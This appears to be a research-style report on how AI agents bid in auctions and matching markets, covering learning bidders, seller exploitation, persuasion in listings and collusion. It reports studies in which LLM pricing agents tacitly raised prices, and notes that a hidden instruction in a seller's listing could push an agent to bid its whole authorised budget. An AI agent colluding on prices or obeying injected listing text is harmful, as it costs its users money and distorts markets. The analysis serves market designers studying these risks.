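Changing the description of a sealed auction is easier than replacing it with a clock auction. Zhu and colleagues added different texts to the rules and measured how far the same four models' bids were, on average, from their values.

| Text added to the rules | Average distance from value ($) |
|---|---|
| None | 3.16 to 3.24 |
| What happens if you win and if you lose | 1.29 |
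| Your bid determines whether you win, not what you pay | 1.95 |
| Consider the worst case for each bid | 3.07 |
| Consider what your rivals will do | 3.93 |
| You dislike risk | 4.71 |

The two texts that helped most explained that under the rules, a bidder's own bid does not set the price it pays. The instruction to think about rivals made bidding worse, probably because it prompted the models to respond to guesses about rivals that should not affect the bid. Another text about rivals did help, lowering the average error to 2.13. It stated that every bidder was rational and asked whether there was a strategy they would all adopt.

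All four models moved in the same direction for each of the two most helpful texts and the two harmful ones. But with only four models, none of these effects is statistically significant when each model counts as a single observation.

A model's explanation was a poor guide to whether its bidding had improved. When the rules stated that the bid doesn't set the price, the bids were much better, but none of the 600 plans repeated the statement. When the models were told to consider the worst case, the share of plans that mentioned worst cases rose from 2 to 43 per cent, but the bids hardly changed. An operator should therefore check what agents bid rather than whether their reasoning sounds right.

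The result for risk is a problem for an open marketplace because the operator doesn't write the agent's instructions. A user who tells an agent to be careful with money may get bids below the true value, even though bidding the true value is still best for a cautious bidder because no other bid ever earns more. The agent's maker can also filter out the operator's explanation, but it can't filter out the clock's prices because the agent has to respond to each one to stay in the auction.

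### Newer models and one misleading phrase

Zhu and colleagues chose older models because models that already bid correctly leave nothing to improve. They also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose bids differed from their values by only $0.03 on average in the standard sealed auction. These models often wrote out a proof that truthful bidding is dominant before bidding.

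Another description of the same auction produced much larger errors. In this version, the highest bid by anyone else was a bidder's "price to win", and the bidder would win and pay that price if its own bid was higher. This accurately describes a second-price auction, and it was modelled on wording that other researchers had designed to make it easier to see why honest bidding is best.

With this description, Claude Sonnet 5 went from bidding exactly its value to missing it by $8.70 on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error rose from $0.12 to $2.24, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini still bid correctly. In 145 plans, most of them written under this description, Claude Sonnet 5 worked out the equilibrium of a first-price auction instead. With three bidders, that means bidding two thirds of one's value, so a bidder with a value of 45 would bid 30. If a rival bid 35, the bidder would lose and miss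 a gain of 10.

The new description left out the words "second-highest bid". Claude Sonnet 5 may have recognised the auction from those words, though the experiment does not establish this. Whatever the cause, a model that bids perfectly under one accurate description of an auction can bid badly under another. Claude Sonnet 5's error under the new description was also larger than any older model's average error under the standard rules, so a more capable model is not always the safer choice.

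Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, found that two models given identical rules bid very differently. Among three bidders, the highest valuation of the item was 90. The bidder with that valuation bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials when played by Llama 4 Scout, but in only one when played by Llama 3.1 8B.

This difference is less serious than it sounds. Llama 3.1 8B's winning bids ranged from 75 to 100 and averaged less than 1 below the true value of 90. The item went to the right bidder every time. If the bidder with the second-highest value, 65, bid honestly, the winner paid 65 and gained 25 whatever it bid in that range. The errors would have mattered only against a closer rival, such as one bidding 80, which would have beaten a bid of 75.

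The 30 correct bids also do not establish that Llama 4 Scout would be truthful in general, because its value was 90 every time. Its results looked less truthful at first, until Albayaydh and Zhao discovered that their program was reading the first number in each reply as the bid instead of the last. Still, their main warning is sound. An operator that checked only whether the highest-value bidder won would have seen no difference between the two models, and would not notice if an agent's owner replaced one with the other.

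### Models and people make different mistakes

In second-price auctions, people tend to bid too high, whereas most models that make mistakes bid too low. Of the five models that Shah and colleagues compared with people in published experiments, only Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to bid too high. In the test by Zhu and colleagues, the same model bid slightly too low on average, so even the direction of a model's errors may depend on the details of the test.

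The models were more like people in which auctions produced the largest bidding errors. Shah and colleagues measured the average distance between actual bids and the bids theory recommends, as a percentage of the average recommended bid. For people, this distance was 24.8 per cent in first-price auctions and 5.6 per cent in second-price auctions. In a setting where bidders' values were related, it was 9.3 per cent in sealed second-price auctions and 5.8 per cent in clock auctions that hid when rivals dropped out. These figures are estimates because the original studies mostly published summaries rather than individual bids.

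GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash also did worse in first-price auctions than in second-price ones, and the clock format improved bidding for every model that produced enough clock bids to compare. The strongest and weakest models did not follow the human pattern. GPT-5 mini bid so close to the theory that its errors were too small to rank the formats by difficulty. The small Llama-3-8B made errors several times as large as people's, and its order of difficulty across the formats was the reverse of theirs.

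An operator could therefore use large models like GPT-4o, which do not reason at length before answering, to get a cheap first estimate of which auction format people will find easier. It should not use them to predict how far people's bids will be from the correct bid, or in which direction. A format that helps people may also make no difference to an agent that already bids correctly.

### Markets without prices

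Some marketplaces allocate things by ranking instead of price. Suppose an operator gives each of three agents, P, Q and R, one free hour on a cluster, in the morning, at noon or at night. P and Q rank morning first, noon second and night last, while R ranks noon first and morning second. The operator gives Q priority over P and R for the morning, and P priority over R for noon.

Under the Boston mechanism, which Boston schools once used to assign places, every acceptance is final. P and Q apply for the morning and R applies for noon. Q gets the morning, R gets noon, and P, which told the truth, gets the night. If P had ranked noon first, it would have got noon because it has priority over R.

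Deferred acceptance keeps every acceptance provisional until the end. P loses the morning to Q, applies for noon and displaces R. R then tries the morning, loses to Q and takes the night, so P keeps noon without lying. Truthful ranking is a dominant strategy for the applicants in this mechanism because a rejection never hurts their chances at the next choice.

Deferred acceptance can leave several applicants with places they would all like to swap. A variant called efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (EADA) reduces this waste. It finds applicants that displaced somebody from a place and later lost that place themselves, cancels those applications, and runs the procedure again. Under EADA, however, applicants can sometimes do better by lying, though it is hard to see when.

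*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on these and two other mechanisms. In one, applicants choose in random order, and in the other, called top trading cycles, they trade their priorities in closed loops. Each market had five applicants and five places, and every agent knew everyone's preferences. A report counted as truthful only if the whole ranking matched the agent's true preferences.

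| Mechanism | Truthful in theory | Truthful reports by models | Truthful reports by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing in random order | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | Varied by model, mostly 70–90% for Gemini | 56–96% |
| EADA | No | 87% | About 70% |
| Boston | No | Far lower than the others | Widespread misreporting |

The human figures come from separate experiments. The closest comparison is for deferred acceptance and EADA, where Hoshino and colleagues reused instructions and two sets of preferences from a study of 500 students. However, the students played 20 rounds, according to *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (2026), whereas each model submitted a single ranking. Across the whole student study, 44 per cent of reports were truthful under deferred acceptance and 67 per cent under EADA.

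People were thus more honest under EADA, where lying can help them, than under deferred acceptance, where it cannot. The models were more honest under deferred acceptance, as theory predicts. They also lied extensively under the Boston mechanism and often got a better place as a result.

Hoshino and colleagues conclude that models are more likely than people to exploit a mechanism that rewards lying, but their evidence only partly supports this. Under EADA, models lied less often than people, and when they did lie, they often got a worse place. People also lie a great deal under the Boston mechanism, although in an earlier experiment they often failed to find the best lie. The models seem better than people at exploiting a simple loophole, but not at finding a complicated one. The models also had everyone else's preferences, which agents in an open marketplace would rarely have.

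The prompt's wording also mattered: GPT-5.2 told the truth less often when the prompt described a job market than when it described schools or nurseries, even though the rules were the same. Gemini was less honest under top trading cycles, which guarantees that agents cannot gain by lying, than under EADA, which does not, so a truthful mechanism does not ensure that agents will tell the truth.

### Asking about one option at a time

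The older models also made mistakes in deferred acceptance when Zhu and colleagues tested them with four applicants and four schools. On average, they put 4.2 per cent of pairs of schools in the wrong order. Each ranking contains six pairs, so this is about one wrong pair for every four rankings. At least roughly three quarters of the rankings were therefore entirely truthful.

Some of the texts that had changed the auction bids had similar effects here:

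- A statement that a rejection only sends an application to the next choice reduced the error to 0.2 per cent.
- Setting out what happens after each acceptance or rejection reduced it to 1.7 per cent.
- An instruction to plan one step ahead raised it to 7.8 per cent.
- An instruction to consider what others expected the agent to do raised it to 9.1 per cent.
- An instruction to dislike risk raised it to almost 19 per cent.

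Zhu and colleagues also tested an obviously strategy-proof version, which asks one applicant at a time whether a particular school is its favourite among those left. An applicant that answers yes gets the school immediately. An operator can use this version only for certain combinations of school priorities.

The usual measure recorded no errors in this test, but it misses wrong answers from applicants that get a school after one answer, because they have not ranked anything. Zhu and colleagues checked the individual decisions and found 16 mistakes in 194 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, three in 210 for Gemma, and none for the other two models. In 13 cases, Claude turned down its favourite school. The prompt may have encouraged this by promising that a rejected school would remain available, when another applicant could take it first. Answering questions might still be easier than submitting a ranking,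 but errors per answer and errors per pair of schools are not comparable.

### What greater capability changes

Well-known truthful mechanisms seem to work better with more capable models. The newer models bid almost perfectly in the standard second-price auction, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were usually honest under deferred acceptance. The same ability can help an agent profit where honesty is not the best strategy. In Dube's first-price test, 17 of 25 models worked out exactly how far below their client's value to bid.

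This affects fairness between users. In a second-price auction, a user whose agent bids the true value loses nothing to a rival with a cleverer strategy, but under the Boston mechanism, users with honest agents lose places to those whose agents find a profitable lie. Hoshino and colleagues therefore recommend stricter guarantees of truthfulness for markets of agents than for markets of people. This seems sensible, because a mechanism that works only while participants overlook its loopholes becomes riskier as their agents improve. But the study compared only two models, so it did not measure how exploitation grows with capability.

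The models may also have done well because they recognised the mechanisms, since textbooks cover all of them. Hoshino and colleagues saw agents name the mechanism and its dominant strategy without any prompting. An agent that recognises a textbook auction may not be able to work out the best strategy for an unfamiliar one, such as an auction that fines the winner if the job fails. Claude Sonnet 5's errors are consistent with this explanation, since a single change of wording led it to solve the wrong auction.

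An operator that writes its own rules should therefore describe them in standard terms, briefly explain why honesty is safe, and test the exact text on the models its participants are likely to use. The tests should include close rivals, because wrong bids cost nothing when the winner's lead is large. The operator should also repeat the tests with instructions that makers and users might add, such as a warning to be careful with money.

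## Bidders that learn from repeated play

An agent that enters thousands of similar auctions can bid well without understanding the rules. It can try different bids, see what each one earns and use the better ones more often. Many online advertisers seem to bid this way. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) cites a study of Microsoft's search engine Bing in which the bidding was largely consistent with this kind of learning.

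With some common learning algorithms, the losing bidder in a second-price auction never ends up bidding its true value, even though no other bid would ever earn it more.

### How a learning bidder picks a bid

Regret here compares what a bidder earned over *T* auctions with what it would have earned by making the same bid every time. Let *b*ₖ be its bid in auction *k*, *r*ₖ the rivals' bids, and *u* its utility. Its regret is

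max Σ *u*(*b*, *r*ₖ) − Σ *u*(*b*ₖ, *r*ₖ),

where the maximum is over the fixed bids *b* and the sums run over all *T* auctions. An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per auction approaches zero as *T* grows, whatever the rivals do.

The standard example is multiplicative weights. The algorithm gives every possible bid a weight of 1 at the start, then repeats three steps:

1. It picks a bid at random, with probability proportional to the weights.
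2. After the auction, it works out what each possible bid would have earned.
3. It multiplies the weight of each bid by exp(η*u*), where *u* is what that bid would have earned and η is the learning rate.

Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents*, set η to the square root of (log *n*)/*T* for *n* possible bids and *T* auctions. With ten possible bids and 10,000 auctions, η is about 0.015. After an auction, the weight of a bid that would have earned 0.5 then rises by about 0.8 per cent, and the weight of a bid that would have earned nothing stays the same.

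Multiplicative weights is also mean-based, in that it rarely picks a bid whose total earnings so far are well below another's. Formally, if one bid's total trails another's by more than γ*T*, the algorithm picks the trailing bid with probability at most γ, where γ approaches zero as *T* grows.

Having no regret is a weaker property than bidding truthfully. A bidder that values an item at 0.5 and always faces a rival bid of 0.8 has no regret whether it bids 0.5, 0.3 or nothing, because none of these bids wins.

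### Why the runner-up stops learning

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, show that this difference costs the seller money. In their main example, two bidders using multiplicative weights compete in a long series of second-price auctions. One always values the item at 1 and the other at 0.5, and neither bids above its value.

At first, both bidders bid almost at random. Bidding its true value of 0.5 is a dominant strategy for the runner-up, so that bid never becomes less likely relative to its other bids. If bids move in steps of 0.01, the runner-up therefore bids 0.5 at least once in every 51 auctions on average. Each time it does, the high bidder would win and earn 0.5 with any bid above 0.5, but would lose with any bid below it. As a result, the high bidder soon almost never bids below 0.5.

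From then on, the runner-up loses whatever it bids. All its bids earn zero, so their weights stop changing. Its few early wins gave the higher bids slightly more weight, but not enough to rule out the lower ones, so its bids stay spread between 0 and 0.5 however long the auctions continue.

The high bidder still wins, as it should, but in the simulation it paid about 0.27 on average, compared with the 0.50 the seller would have received under truthful bidding. In a reverse auction for hiring, the same bidding behavior would make the wholesaler overpay.

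Aggarwal and colleagues extend the result to deterministic truthful auctions in general, which choose the winner without randomness. They also find that the runner-up fails to learn its true value if its learning rate is no higher than the winner's. In many auctions, including the second-price auction, it succeeds if its rate is much higher, meaning that the ratio of its rate to the winner's grows without limit as *T* grows.

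Suppose that, before the winner settles on high bids, the runner-up earns 300 more in total by bidding its true value than it would by bidding some lower amount. With a learning rate of 0.001, the true value then has exp(0.3) ≈ 1.35 times the weight of the lower bid, and the runner-up uses both often. With a rate of 0.01, the true value has exp(3) ≈ 20 times the weight.

An operator cannot set the learning rates of outside agents. If the bidders choose theirs before anyone knows which has the higher value, the runner-up fails to learn at least half the time.

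All this assumes that each bidder's value stays the same. Aggarwal and colleagues contrast this setting with the one in Feng and colleagues (2021), where every bidder draws a new value before each auction and bidders do learn to be truthful in second-price auctions. A bidder with a value of 0.5 sometimes meets a rival with a value of 0.3 and sometimes one with 0.48, so it keeps learning that low bids lose auctions it could have won at a profit. Kolumbus and Nisan point out another difference, that the bidders in Feng and colleagues' work first bid at random for a long phase.

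The result is therefore more worrying for some marketplaces than others. Two providers with steady costs that compete every day for the same invoice job are close to the fixed-value case, while providers that bid on a changing mix of jobs are closer to the case where values vary.

### Adding randomness so that the loser keeps learning

The runner-up stops learning because many of its bids earn the same. Aggarwal and colleagues solve this with strictly truthful auctions, in which bidding its true value earns a bidder more than any other bid, whatever its rivals do. They prove that any number of mean-based no-regret bidders learn to bid truthfully in any such auction.

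Their example is the staircase auction. The operator picks one of two bidders at random, ignoring their bids, and gives that bidder the item with probability equal to its bid, on a scale from 0 to 1. One way to run it is to draw a price at random between 0 and 1 and sell to the chosen bidder if it bid at least that price. A bidder with value *v* that bids *b* then earns

*vb*/2 − *b*²/4

on average. This is largest at *b* = *v*, and any other bid costs the bidder (*v* − *b*)²/4. A runner-up with a value of 0.5 earns 0.0625 by bidding 0.5 and 0.0525 by bidding 0.3, even if its rival always bids 1.

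The staircase auction on its own often gives the item to the bidder who values it less, or to nobody. When bidders with values of 1 and 0.5 bid truthfully, it raises 0.31 on average. But a mixture of a truthful auction and a strictly truthful one is strictly truthful, so the operator can use the staircase in only 5 per cent of auctions and the second-price rule in the rest. Average revenue then approaches 0.49 once both bidders have learned to bid truthfully, compared with 0.27 under the second-price rule alone.

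The operator faces a trade-off in choosing the share of staircase auctions, *q*. With the usual learning rate, a truthful bid has to earn about √*T* more in total than the alternatives before the algorithm drops them. Only the staircase auctions reliably add to that lead, so learning takes about √*T*/*q* auctions, and the operator loses revenue in all of them. Afterwards, it continues to lose revenue on the staircase auctions, in proportion to *qT*. The sum √*T*/*q* + *qT* is smallest when *q* is 1/*T*^(1/4), and the total loss is then proportional to *T*^(3/4).

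Aggarwal and colleagues prove that no truthful auction kept unchanged for all *T* rounds can do better than this in the worst case. The operator can do much better by changing the rules once. It runs the staircase auction for a number of rounds proportional to √*T*, until the bidders are truthful, then switches permanently to the second-price auction. The runner-up's weights freeze again after the switch, but now they favour its true value. The loss is proportional to √*T*, and against bidders with a learning rate of 1/√*T*, no schedule fixed in advance can make it grow more slowly. For a million auctions, *T*^(3/4) is about 31,600 and √*T* is 1,000, though the actual losses also depend on constants that grow as the operator allows finer bids.

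The operator has to fix the date of the switch before bidding starts. If it waited until the bids looked truthful, bidders could influence the date. The analysis of revenue losses also assumes two bidders that never bid above their value and can work out what every possible bid would have earned. In an open marketplace, bidders come and go, so a runner-up that arrived after the switch would have no chance to learn. The operator would have to repeat the staircase phase for newcomers or accept the larger loss from a permanent mixture.

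### Why a user might mislead a bidder that works well

In the earlier examples, users gained by misreporting because their agent, or a cap on its bids, served honest users badly. With learning bidders, a user can gain by misreporting even if its agent has no regret.

Suppose a user values the item at 0.4 and a rival values it at 0.5. If both report honestly to their multiplicative-weights agents, the first user's agent loses every auction in the long run and earns nothing, though no other bids would have done better against those it faced. If the first user instead reports a value of 1, its agent wins every auction after the early learning period. The rival's agent becomes the runner-up that never learns, and the price averages about 0.27. The first user gains about 0.13 per auction, and the item goes to the user who values it less.

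This is consistent with the theorem about second-price auctions, which holds the rivals' bids fixed. Here, the false report changes what the rival's agent learns to bid. Kolumbus and Nisan find many equilibria between the users, in which one reports as high a value as possible and the other reports a value low enough to lose. The seller's revenue depends on the loser's report, so their analysis cannot predict it.

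Their companion paper, *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), shows that the problem extends well beyond auctions. In one of its examples, with the numbers rescaled, two firms sell the same service. The price is 120 minus the total quantity, and each unit costs either firm 60. Each firm tells its own no-regret agent its cost, and the agent learns how much to sell.

| Reported costs | Quantities sold | Price | Profits |
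|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 20 and 20 | 80 | 400 and 400 |
| 45 and 60 | 30 and 15 | 75 | 450 and 225 |
| 48 and 48 | 24 and 24 | 72 | 288 and 288 |

If the first firm understates its cost, its agent sells more than the true cost justifies, but the second firm's agent learns to sell less in response. The second firm can do the same. In equilibrium both report a cost of 48 and earn less than if both had reported their true costs, though their customers pay less.

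First-price auctions give ordinary bidders a reason to shade their bids, but they are safer for users of learning agents. The winner pays its own bid, so its agent keeps trying to win for less. When it bids too low, the runner-up's agent wins and learns that higher bids are worth making. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if the bids of two mean-based agents settle into a stable pattern, the bidder with the higher value wins almost every time and pays close to the second-highest value. For their users, the auction then works like a second-price auction, so honest reports are best. The user with a value of 0.4 could still win by reporting 1, but would pay about 0.5 and lose about 0.1 each time.

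*Optimal Type-Dependent Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Autobidding Agents with Budgets* (2025) extends the result to first-price auctions with a reserve price. The winning bid in these auctions almost always approaches the reserve or the second-highest value, whichever is greater. But if a high-value bidder doesn't care what it pays, its bids may not settle.

The advantage of the first-price format can disappear when the operator sells more than one item. Kolumbus and Nisan simulated the sale of two advertising slots, one with half as many clicks as the other, to two users with equal values. When both users reported their values honestly, the seller received 31 per cent of the total value. But each user had an incentive to misreport. In equilibrium, one reported a very high value and the other about half its true value, and the seller's share fell to 11 per cent.

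### How a seller can exploit learning

So far, the auction rules have been fixed or have followed a harmless schedule. Braverman and colleagues study a seller that designs its schedule to exploit a mean-based buyer.

In their example, with values multiplied by 100, a buyer draws a new value before each of 1,200 rounds. The value is 25 half the time, 50 a quarter of the time and 100 a quarter of the time. The best fixed price earns the seller 25 per round, or 30,000 in total. The seller instead lets the buyer choose in every round between bidding zero and getting nothing, or bidding 100 and getting the item. The item is free in the first 600 rounds and costs 100 in the last 600.

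The buyer's algorithm keeps a separate record for each value. For a value of 100, bidding 100 never does worse than bidding zero. For a value of 50, bidding 100 gains 50 in each round with that value in the first half and loses 50 in each such round in the second, so its total stays positive until the end. For a value of 25, the early gains from bidding 100 run out by about round 800, and the algorithm then stops buying at that value. The seller earns 100 in each round from 601 to 800 and in half of the remaining 400, for a total of 40,000.

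The buyer has no regret at the end, because no fixed bid would have done better for any of its values. Yet it spent half the game paying 100 for items that were often worth 50 to it. By offering more options with carefully timed prices, the seller can take almost the whole value of the items (60,000 here). *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends this to several buyers and shows that the seller doesn't need to know which mean-based algorithm they use.

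A seller can still exploit a buyer that never bids above its value, though less easily. In the same example, the seller can accept only bids of 50 for the first 400 rounds and then also accept bids of 25, with buyers paying what they bid. When the item is worth 100, the algorithm keeps bidding 50 to the end, because that bid earned so much while the seller was rejecting bids of 25. The seller makes 35,000.

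Braverman and colleagues also designed a no-regret algorithm that resists this. For each value, it compares its results with those it would have got by playing as if the value were lower. With a value of 50, the comparison would show that its policy for a value of 25 had stopped buying at round 800 and was doing better. Against this algorithm, the seller can earn essentially no more than by charging the best fixed price.

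*From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (Zhao, 2026) shows that any no-regret algorithm, including multiplicative weights, can have similar protection if it learns how to divide the range of possible values between bids, rather than learning a separate bid for each value. For example, it might bid 0 for the lowest 40 per cent of values, 50 for the next 35 per cent and 100 for the rest. If all bidders do this, the seller's average revenue can exceed that of the best truthful auction only by an amount that shrinks towards zero. This holds even if the seller changes the auction format every round, as long as a higher bid never reduces the chance of winning and a bid of zero costs nothing.

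The protection covers single-item auctions, and the agents' makers must adopt it. Users are unlikely to notice that their agent lacks it, because the seller follows its announced rules in every auction and the agent's regret is low. Operators could help by committing to a price schedule before bidding starts and publishing it, but this protects only users whose agents take the schedule into account.

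### Learning to keep bids low

Bidders can also end up keeping prices down together. Unlike a bidding ring, they need not have agreed on anything.

This can happen even when both bidders have low regret. Kolumbus and Nisan give an example of a first-price auction with two bidders that both value an item at 1. The bidders always match each other, bidding 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73, each a quarter of the time, and ties are broken at random. The seller receives about 0.46 on average instead of nearly 1, and each bidder earns an average of 0.27. A bidder that always bid just above 0.46 would win half the time and gain 0.54 per win, which also averages 0.27, and no other fixed bid does better. An operator that checked both bidders for regret would therefore find none. Mean-based algorithms cannot settle into this pattern, but two makers could program their agents to follow it as long as the other agent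 does.

The best-known evidence that simple programs can reach low prices by themselves comes from Q-learning, a widely used method that estimates how much each action will earn now and later. A Q-learning program usually makes the bid with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another. In its basic form, it updates only the estimate for the bid it made, whereas multiplicative weights updates them all.

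Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, ran 1,000 simulations of a million auctions each, with two Q-learning bidders that both valued the item at 1. Bids rose to the competitive level, close to 1, in second-price auctions but averaged 0.24 in first-price auctions.

Suppose two bidders share a low bid of 0.20 until one tries a higher bid and starts winning. The loser then experiments with other bids. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so it profits most by winning narrowly. It moves down to 0.25, and the two are likely to return to a shared low bid. In a second-price auction, the winner's own bid doesn't affect what it pays, so it has no incentive to lower that bid.

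Banchio and Skrzypacz also found that first-price bids rose to the competitive level when the operator told bidders the lowest bid that would have won, because bidders could then update their estimates for every possible bid. Google began to publish this figure when it moved its display-advertising auctions to the first-price format in 2019. Publishing it might instead help more sophisticated agents collude, because bidders that can see each other's behaviour can more easily punish anyone who breaks a tacit agreement.

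Later work has made the difference between formats look much less general. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) notes that the evidence came from specific implementations of identical Q-learning agents. Rawat's *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) initially reported results similar to those of Banchio and Skrzypacz, according to Aggarwal and colleagues. But the March 2026 version, which varies many more conditions at once, finds that the format hardly affects revenue when bidders use Q-learning and have constant values. This is an average over many settings, so the format could still have a large effect in the particular market that Banchio and Skrzypacz simulated.

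Rawat also tested contextual bandits, which use information about the current auction to estimate what each bid will earn, and budget pacing, which adjusts bids so that a fixed budget lasts. Pacing is closer to what large advertising platforms use.

| Study | How the bidders work | Format with the higher revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Kolumbus and Nisan | Multiplicative weights, two bidders with different fixed values | First-price |
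| Banchio and Skrzypacz | Q-learning, two bidders with the same fixed value | Second-price |
| Rawat | Q-learning, constant values, many settings | Neither |
| Rawat | Contextual bandits | Second-price |
| Rawat | Budget pacing | First-price |

An operator that doesn't know which algorithms its participants use therefore cannot pick the safer format from this evidence. The number of bidders is a better guide, since more bidders raised revenue in all six of Rawat's experiments. In the experiments without budget limits, no other factor mattered as much. The operator still needs to make sure that the extra bidders have separate owners.

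Rawat calls the pattern "bid suppression" rather than "collusion" because low bids can have several causes. A program may have learned to punish rivals, may have stopped experimenting too early, or may be pacing its budget. These can look identical in the operator's records but require different responses. An operator that mistook budget pacing for collusion and switched to second-price auctions would lower its revenue.

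### Language models that set prices

Language models learn from repeated play differently, by reading a record of past rounds in their context. Most of the evidence concerns sellers that post prices. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish et al., 2024) put agents in a simulated market where competing sellers of similar products repeatedly set prices at the same time. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes the set-up as two GPT-4 agents playing for 300 periods, with an instruction to maximize long-run profit and a record of recent periods.

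The pricing agents raised their prices above the competitive level although nobody had told them to collude, and small changes in the prompt substantially affected how far prices rose. With one prompt, the agents wrote more about sustaining prices and reacting to competitors, while with another they wrote more about undercutting and trying new prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) objects that this correlation between written reasoning and prices does not establish that the reasoning caused the prices. An operator that searched agents' reasoning for signs of collusion could therefore miss collusion, or flag reasoning that had no effect on prices.

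A market with many different models is not necessarily safer. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that differences in model size alone do not prevent high prices and can even support them, because the larger model sets a high price and the smaller one follows. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (October 2026) likewise finds that mixing models does not reliably disrupt collusion. It also finds no sign that pairs of the same model collude more strongly because they are alike.

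The evidence is mixed on whether telling agents not to collude works. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports that GPT-5-mini's prices were sensitive to a plain instruction to avoid collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites another study in which a prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion, but a mechanism that enforced the rules did. Enforcement is also more practical in an open marketplace, because an agent's maker can leave the prohibition out of the prompt.

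## Messages that change an agent's bid

Small changes in a prompt can raise the prices that a language model sets. A buying agent has to read sellers' listings, so sellers write part of its prompt.

In economic theory, a message affects a bid only by changing what the bidder believes about the facts. Suppose a seller of scanned documents says the scans are clean, and a bidder values clean scans at 60 and poor ones at 20. The bidder should bid more if it believes the statement and ignore it otherwise. The seller gains nothing by making the same statement more enthusiastically. But a language model's bid can also depend on the enthusiasm, the order of the listings, or instructions hidden in them.

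Sun and colleagues call the missing property persuasion robustness. Let φ(*m*) be the task-relevant facts in a message *m*. An agent is persuasion-robust if it submits the same bid in response to any two messages *m* and *m*′ with φ(*m*) = φ(*m*′). If it bids partly at random, the probability distribution of its bids must be the same for both messages.

An agent can have the property without being honest or having good judgement. An agent that always bids half its user's value has it, and one that believes every false claim may have it too. The property concerns what other participants write, whereas the errors that Zhu and colleagues found arose when the marketplace's own description of its rules misled bidders. Evaluators also need the property, because a provider can send persuasive text with its work.

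### How far a limited shift can distort an auction

Sun and colleagues model persuasion as an error of limited size. Without persuasion, a bidder with value *v* bids *v*. After reading a message *m*, it bids *v* + δ(*m*), where the shift δ(*m*) can differ between bidders but always lies between −δ and δ.

Suppose two bidders in a second-price auction value an item at 100 and 90, and messages can shift each bid by up to 8.

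| Messages | Bids | Winner's value | Price | Winner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 100 and 90 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Lower the first bid, raise the second | 92 and 98 | 90 | 92 | −2 |
| Raise both bids | 108 and 98 | 100 | 98 | 2 |

In the second case, the wrong bidder wins and pays 92 for an item it values at 90. Welfare, measured here as the item's value to the winner, falls by 10.

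The loss could have been larger, but no more than 16. The first bidder bids at least 92, so any bidder that beats it must also bid at least 92 and therefore value the item at 84 or more. In general, the loss is at most 2δ, because persuasion can lower the best bidder's bid by up to δ and raise the winner's by up to δ.

To cause this kind of loss deliberately, someone would have to know which bidder values the item more and send each bidder a different message. The seller has little reason to do so, since it receives only 2 more than from honest bids.

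Raising both bids is easier and more profitable. Adding 8 to every bid leaves the bids in the same order, so the same bidder wins, but the second-highest bid rises by 8 and the winner pays the seller 8 more. The seller can do this with one enthusiastic listing for everybody, without knowing anyone's value. If no single bid rises by more than 8, the second-highest bid can't either, so no other set of shifts would earn the seller more.

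If the operator takes a percentage of each sale, it too earns more when listings inflate bids, so it has less reason to police them. It also cannot detect the inflation from the bids alone, because honest bidders with values of 108 and 98 would have submitted the same bids. The winner still gains from the auction, but only because its value exceeds the runner-up's by more than 8. With values of 100 and 95, it would pay 103 and lose 3.

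Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the limit δ is an assumption. An agent that obeys an instruction hidden in a listing might bid everything it is allowed to spend. If its user values an item at 60 and has authorised 80, the instruction could shift the bid by 20.

### What a sentence is worth to a model

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the effect of sellers' wording as a price premium. They showed a model two products with the same price, ratings and specifications, and added a sentence to one description. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The table gives that premium for headphones.

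| Sentence added | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| "Recommended by audio experts" | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| "Only a few left in stock" | 1.6% | 0 or less | 0 |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" (the rival's read "1 out of 10 buyers returns it") | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0 |

Only the last row tests persuasion robustness, because the sales figures and recommendations in the other rows are information if they are true. In the last row, both products have the same return rate, yet GPT-4o would pay a premium of about $29 on a $130 pair of headphones. Changing a percentage to a fraction, however, had no effect on its choices.

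An operator who ranked the messages by how often GPT-4o chose each product at equal prices would have got the order wrong. GPT-4o chose the product described as having few left in stock 95 per cent of the time and the one described as kept by nine in ten buyers 72 per cent of the time, although the message about buyers keeping it was worth 14 times as much.

These premiums are not direct estimates of δ. Buecheler and colleagues found that rephrasing the task changed the larger premiums by up to about 8 percentage points. The models were also comparing two products and had not been given a value to bid. Messages may have less influence on an agent whose user has told it that an item is worth 60.

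Newer models respond to wording too. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) asked GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini to choose between two software tools for a task, using descriptions like those providers write for registries. Adding four kinds of praise with no checkable claims, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool", made the models choose a tool 44 and 43 percentage points more often, respectively. Adding a verifiable specification had about the same effect as adding a single superlative.

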